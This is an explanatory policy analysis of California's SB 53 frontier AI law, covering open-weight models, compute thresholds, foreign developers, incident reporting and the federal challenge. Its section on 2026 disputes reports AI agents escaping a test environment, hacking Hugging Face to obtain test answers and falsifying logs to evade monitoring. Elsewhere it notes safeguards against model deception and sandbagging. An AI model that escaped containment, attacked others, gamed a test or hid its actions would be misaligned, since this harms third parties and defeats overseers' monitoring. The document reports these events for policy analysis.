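| Feature | SB 1047 as enrolled | SB 53 as enacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Compute test kept, cost test replaced |
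| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the copies they control | No requirement | Dropped |
| Derivatives | Duties on testing, safeguards and release extend to other people's modified copies | No separate category | Dropped |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No general duty, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | Dropped |
| Bar on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar | Dropped |
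| Audits | Independent audit every year | No audit, but large developers must describe their use of outside assessors | Dropped |
| Published safety plan | Redacted safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework, for large developers | Already in SB 1047 |
| Public report on each model | No separate report | Required at release | New |
| Internal use | No use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance | Confidential risk summaries from large developers | Ban replaced by reporting |
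| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including theft of weights | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger, with theft included only if someone is hurt | Already in SB 1047, now narrower |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles | Already in SB 1047, now narrower |
| CalCompute | Consortium to plan a public cluster | Consortium to plan a public cluster | Already in SB 1047 |
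| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Lower, but available without harm |

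## How SB 53 applies to open-weight developers

SB 53 applies the same rules to developers whether they publish their models' weights or keep them on their own servers. The amount of computing power a developer used in training determines whether it has duties under the law, and its revenue determines how extensive those duties are.

### Publishing weights counts as deployment

A frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The developer must therefore publish a report whether it posts the model's weights for others to use, modify and copy, or keeps the model on its own computers and lets customers' programs send it requests through an application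 programming interface (API).

SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore send an unfinished model's weights to a few university labs for testing without first publishing a report. A public download page would be hard to fit into this exception, even if the developer called it a research release, because anyone could download the model for any purpose.

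The statute has no exemption for open-source or open-weight models. It mentions the open-source community only once, in a section on keeping the definitions up to date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider input from academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community.

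Open-source groups therefore have a formal say on the thresholds, but the review does not cover the definition of "deploy" or the duties the law imposes. The department's recommendations must also keep the definitions focused on the most advanced models and well-resourced developers. Recommending the exclusion of every open model, however advanced, would not meet that requirement.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, partially exempts open models. But a model large enough to fall under SB 53 would normally lose this exemption, because it would be well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

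### Five developers

The table applies SB 53 to five hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Frontier developer? | Framework and risk summaries | Fines under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm with $20 billion in revenue publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, a large one | Required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The same firm offers the model only through an API | Yes, a large one | Required | Up to $1 million per violation |
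| A start-up with $60 million in revenue publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Not required | None |
| A laboratory fine-tunes the large firm's model with 10^23 FLOP | Probably not | Not required | None |
| A foreign company publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, on the wording | Required if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same as for an American company, but hard to collect |

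The large firm has the same duties whether it releases the model openly or through an API, though some details of its report would differ. For example, its section on use restrictions would describe a licence for the open release and terms of service for the API.

The open release should also lead to a broader risk assessment. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "deployment" of a model, and deployment includes making the model available for modification. If the firm can foresee that someone will fine-tune away the model's refusals and use it to make a pathogen, publishing the weights creates that risk. Testing only the original version would miss it. But the statute doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be, so a firm could do a superficial one and still comply, as long as it followed its own framework and did not mislead anyone.

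The start-up is a frontier developer despite its small revenue. It has the lighter duties that SB 53 places on smaller frontier developers, but it does not have to assess whether the model could help cause a catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, overlooks these lighter duties when it describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

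The $500 million revenue threshold especially favours open-weight start-ups. A company that gives its model away will probably earn less than one that charges for access to an equally capable model, so it can stay below the threshold for longer.

Whether a developer counts as large also depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose the start-up publishes its weights in 2027 and its revenue that year grows to $600 million. It becomes a large frontier developer in 2028 and has to write a framework, but by then people have had the weights for months. If it had kept the model on its own servers, it could still apply the framework's precautions.

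### Whose computing power counts after fine-tuning

The laboratory's position depends on SB 53's clause on how to add up a model's computing power. The total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause doesn't specify whether the developer must have done the original training run itself.

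The two possible readings give different results for a laboratory that fine-tunes another company's model.

| Original training | Laboratory's fine-tuning | If both count | If only the laboratory's own computing counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | Above the threshold | Below it |
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26 | Below it |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Above the threshold | Above it |

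If original training and fine-tuning compute both count toward SB 53's threshold, a student who spends $50 fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model has produced a frontier model. The student might have to publish a report before sharing it and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite conclusion. It refers to a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used", or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The student used only $50 worth of computing power. The most natural reading of the two definitions together is that the fine-tuned model is still a frontier model, because the original training counts toward the threshold, but the student is not a frontier developer.

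Fine-tuners are arguably frontier developers too, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the clause that counts the original training run. Courts must also interpret the statute liberally to support its purposes. But according to the legislature's findings, one of those purposes is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and treating every fine-tuner as a frontier developer would burden them.

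The narrower reading also gives the clause a sensible purpose, which is to stop a company from treating its own model as two smaller projects. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good results). Each stage is below the threshold, but together they exceed it, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The broader reading can be hard to apply because fine-tuners may not know how much computing power went into the original model. SB 1047's June draft required the original developer to give fine-tuners enough information to apply the draft's threshold. SB 53 does not list training compute among the facts a developer must publish about its model.

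On the better reading, a fine-tuner becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 FLOP itself, over three times the amount at which SB 1047 would have transferred responsibility. A fine-tuner who stays below 10^26 FLOP can release a model with its safeguards removed and have no duties under SB 53. The original developer doesn't have to publish a report on the modified version either, because it hasn't deployed that version.

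A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own models must publish a report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and those words do not require it to have trained the original. If it fine-tunes a rival's open-weight frontier model and sells access to the result, publishing a report would be safest.

### Foreign developers

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model. It does not require the person to be in California or do business there, and it counts revenue wherever the developer earned it. Under the statute's wording, a Chinese or French company that publishes the weights of a frontier model is therefore a frontier developer.

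California courts usually presume that state laws do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended them to. The Attorney General would also have to show that the company had enough connection with the state for a court to hear the case. A company that sells API access to Californian customers probably has enough connection. The connection is weaker if the company only posts weights on a website open to everyone. Even if the state won a fine of $1 million, it might be unable to collect it from a company with no American office or bank account.

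This problem affects open-weight developers more than closed ones. A foreign company that sells access to its model would not want to lose its Californian customers and their payments. If it only gives the weights away, it can ignore the law and Californians can still download the model. In September 2026, Wiener acknowledged to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that people could already download "countless" open models, many developed overseas.

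### Open models below the threshold

SB 53 may cover few open-weight models so far. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three of the models it tracked were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to CSIS. Those three, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all launched as hosted services. The real number is probably higher, since many companies do not disclose how much computing power they use.

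Some influential open-weight models are well below the threshold. DeepSeek reported training V3, the basis for its R1 model, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about one thirtieth of the threshold. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports that training the larger version took 2.1 million hours on one type of chip. At 10^15 operations per second, the most that chip could do at the usual precision, this comes to at most 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

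SB 53 therefore would not require OpenAI to publish a report if it released gpt-oss today, even though OpenAI is a large company that also trains frontier models. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required one, but the September amendments excluded models below the threshold. This change applied to both open and closed models, but it particularly helped companies that publish smaller models and keep their largest ones private.

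SB 53's whistleblower protections do extend to these smaller models, because their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, not only its frontier models. An employee in a safety role could therefore report that an open-weight model like gpt-oss was dangerous, even though the company would not have to publish anything about the model.

Developers can also make capable small models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train and modify a model, but does not mention the computing power used to train the larger model from which it was distilled. A distilled model with published weights could therefore gain many abilities from a frontier model without qualifying as a frontier model under the law.

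New York's legislature considered closing this gap. An early version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered distilled models if the computing power cost at least $5 million. CSIS attributes the provision to concern about DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that lawmakers dropped it because other techniques might also produce small but powerful models.

### Incidents, theft and safeguards after release

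A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of "its" frontier models within 15 days of discovering it. SB 1047 required reports only for copies under the developer's control. SB 53 has no such limit, so a downloaded copy could count as one of the developer's models. The legislature also declined the trade associations' request to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. A developer that learned of a disaster involving a fine-tuned copy would therefore be wise to report it.

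SB 53 does not require developers to look for incidents. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. If the developer hosts the model, it might find the terrorist's questions in its records the next day and report the incident within two weeks. If the terrorist ran a downloaded copy, the developer might learn of the model's role only from a trial two years later. It would comply fully by reporting the incident within 15 days of that discovery.

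SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so it could ignore the people most likely to notice misuse of a downloaded model.

The definition of a critical safety incident could also have the odd effect of giving open-weight developers with stricter licences a heavier reporting duty. One type of incident is unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. If a licence lets people modify the weights for any purpose, their changes are authorised. If it forbids removing safeguards and someone does so anyway, the change is arguably unauthorised, and the developer may have to report a resulting injury. Under either licence, the developer would have to report harm on a catastrophic scale once it learned of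 it.

Another type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. After release, this can happen only with copies the developer still runs. If a downloaded copy deceives its user in the same way, this part of the definition doesn't cover it, though the developer would have to report it if users lost control of the model and someone died.

The rules on theft fit open release better. A large developer's framework must describe how it secures "unreleased" weights, so the duty ends when the developer publishes them. The duty still matters before publication, because a thief could release the model before the developer has finished testing it or decided whether to publish it.

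A large developer also has to describe its safeguards and then follow its own framework. Suppose a company writes one framework for all its models, promising to monitor every frontier model for attempts to make weapons and to close the accounts responsible. The company can do this with its API, but if it publishes the weights of a frontier model, it will break the promise and could be fined. It could avoid this by writing separate commitments for open releases, which SB 53 would let it make much weaker.

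### Unequal burden and unequal protection

Open-weight developers can argue that the same duties burden them more. They have to consider what others might do after modifying a model, which is harder to test than how a hosted service behaves. They also have to be careful about their public claims. If a company offers a model only through an API, it may be accurate to say that the model refuses to help with biological weapons, but the same claim about published weights could mislead if the company knows that cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals and doesn't mention it.

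These burdens are modest compared with those under SB 1047. A developer can avoid the misleading statement by adding a sentence about fine-tuning and then release the model. The broader risk assessment may take more work, but large developers decide how to conduct it. Some duties are also lighter for open-weight developers. They have no usage records in which to discover incidents, so they may have to report fewer than a hosted developer that monitors its users closely.

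The stronger complaint is that the same duties protect the public less when the weights are open. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report "concurrently with" the model, so independent experts may find a serious mistake in the risk assessment only after the developer can no longer recall the weights.

The legislature could have dealt with this by requiring large developers to publish their reports 30 days before releasing any frontier model's weights. Experts could then object while the developer could still change its mind. The requirement would also delay every open release, including the harmless ones, and give hosted competitors a month's advantage. Because SB 53 affects only the largest models, the delay seems worth accepting for a chance to catch a mistake before it becomes irreversible.

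A false statement about an open model is easier to expose than one about a closed model, because outsiders can repeat the developer's tests on the published weights. This is useful because SB 53 does not require outside audits, but exposing a false statement would mainly help people prepare for the model's misuse and judge the developer's next release.

### Disputes over compliance in 2026

Two disputes in SB 53's first year show that what the law requires of a company depends heavily on the wording of its framework and on the definition of an incident. Both concern models that OpenAI ran on its own computers.

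Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI had classified the model as high risk but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

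OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model posed a high cyber risk "in conjunction with" an ability to act on its own for long periods. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it released with the model.

If a framework has two plausible meanings, the Attorney General will find it hard to prove that a company broke it. SB 53 also excuses statements a company makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Companies therefore benefit from writing vague promises. The same problem could arise with open release if a developer promised "appropriate safeguards" in its framework without specifying whether they had to survive fine-tuning.

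The second dispute began in the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out many steps with little supervision. According to Mission Local, the escaped agents used a software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face. The research nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack, apparently to get the answers to the test. In August, a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

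At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His conclusion is easy to understand for the parts of the definition that require death, injury or catastrophic damage, but less obvious for the part about deception. METR found that the agents had falsified some of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around OpenAI's monitoring.

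SB 53 excludes deception during a test only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The incident would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state may have decided that it did not. But hundreds of agents escaped, hid their actions and attacked another company, which is at least some evidence of such a risk.

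Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, and OpenAI has since called for a stronger law. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

The Hugging Face case would have been harder to investigate if someone had run the agents from downloaded weights. METR could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI had the agents' messages and records and chose to share some of them. An individual running an open-weight model might keep no records or refuse to share them. SB 53's rule on deception would not have applied, because the agents would have been evading that person's monitoring rather than the developer's.

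In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) advised California to make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. It left open which companies the law should cover. Its thirteen authors included Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an early critic of SB 1047, served on the report's advisory group and now works at OpenAI.

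### Other states

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as sharing SB 53's focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In May 2026, Connecticut also passed whistleblower protections for work on frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

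New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. It places duties on developers only and gives them 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further by requiring developers to undergo outside evaluations, whether or not they publish their weights. California's legislature considered this requirement for SB 53 and then dropped it.

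CSIS found that these laws and the European rules differ mainly in who has duties, how large a model must be to be covered, and which risks and harms count. It did not identify open release as one of the main differences. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan also omit SB 1047's shutdown duty, so they regulate large models without requiring developers to control every copy.

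### The federal threat

SB 53 became "a top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

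The executive order cannot cancel SB 53 by itself. Congress can override state law, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If a court struck down one section, the others would survive. As of September 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the greater immediate risk was a lawsuit.

a16z, as Andreessen Horowitz calls itself, has made an argument that such a lawsuit could use, similar to its constitutional objection to SB 1047. It says states risk exceeding their authority when they set rules for how companies build models, because those rules affect the whole national market, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

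The argument has some force, because a company can't easily train one model for California and another for Nevada. But state laws often affect businesses elsewhere. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information and follow their own plans, and it doesn't set rules for how they train their models.

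SB 53 could be easier to challenge than the pork law, which applied to meat sold in California, because SB 53 is not limited to models that companies sell or offer there. A court might avoid this problem by applying SB 53 only to developers with a real connection to the state. The law would then still apply to most large American developers but would be weaker against a foreign company that only publishes weights.
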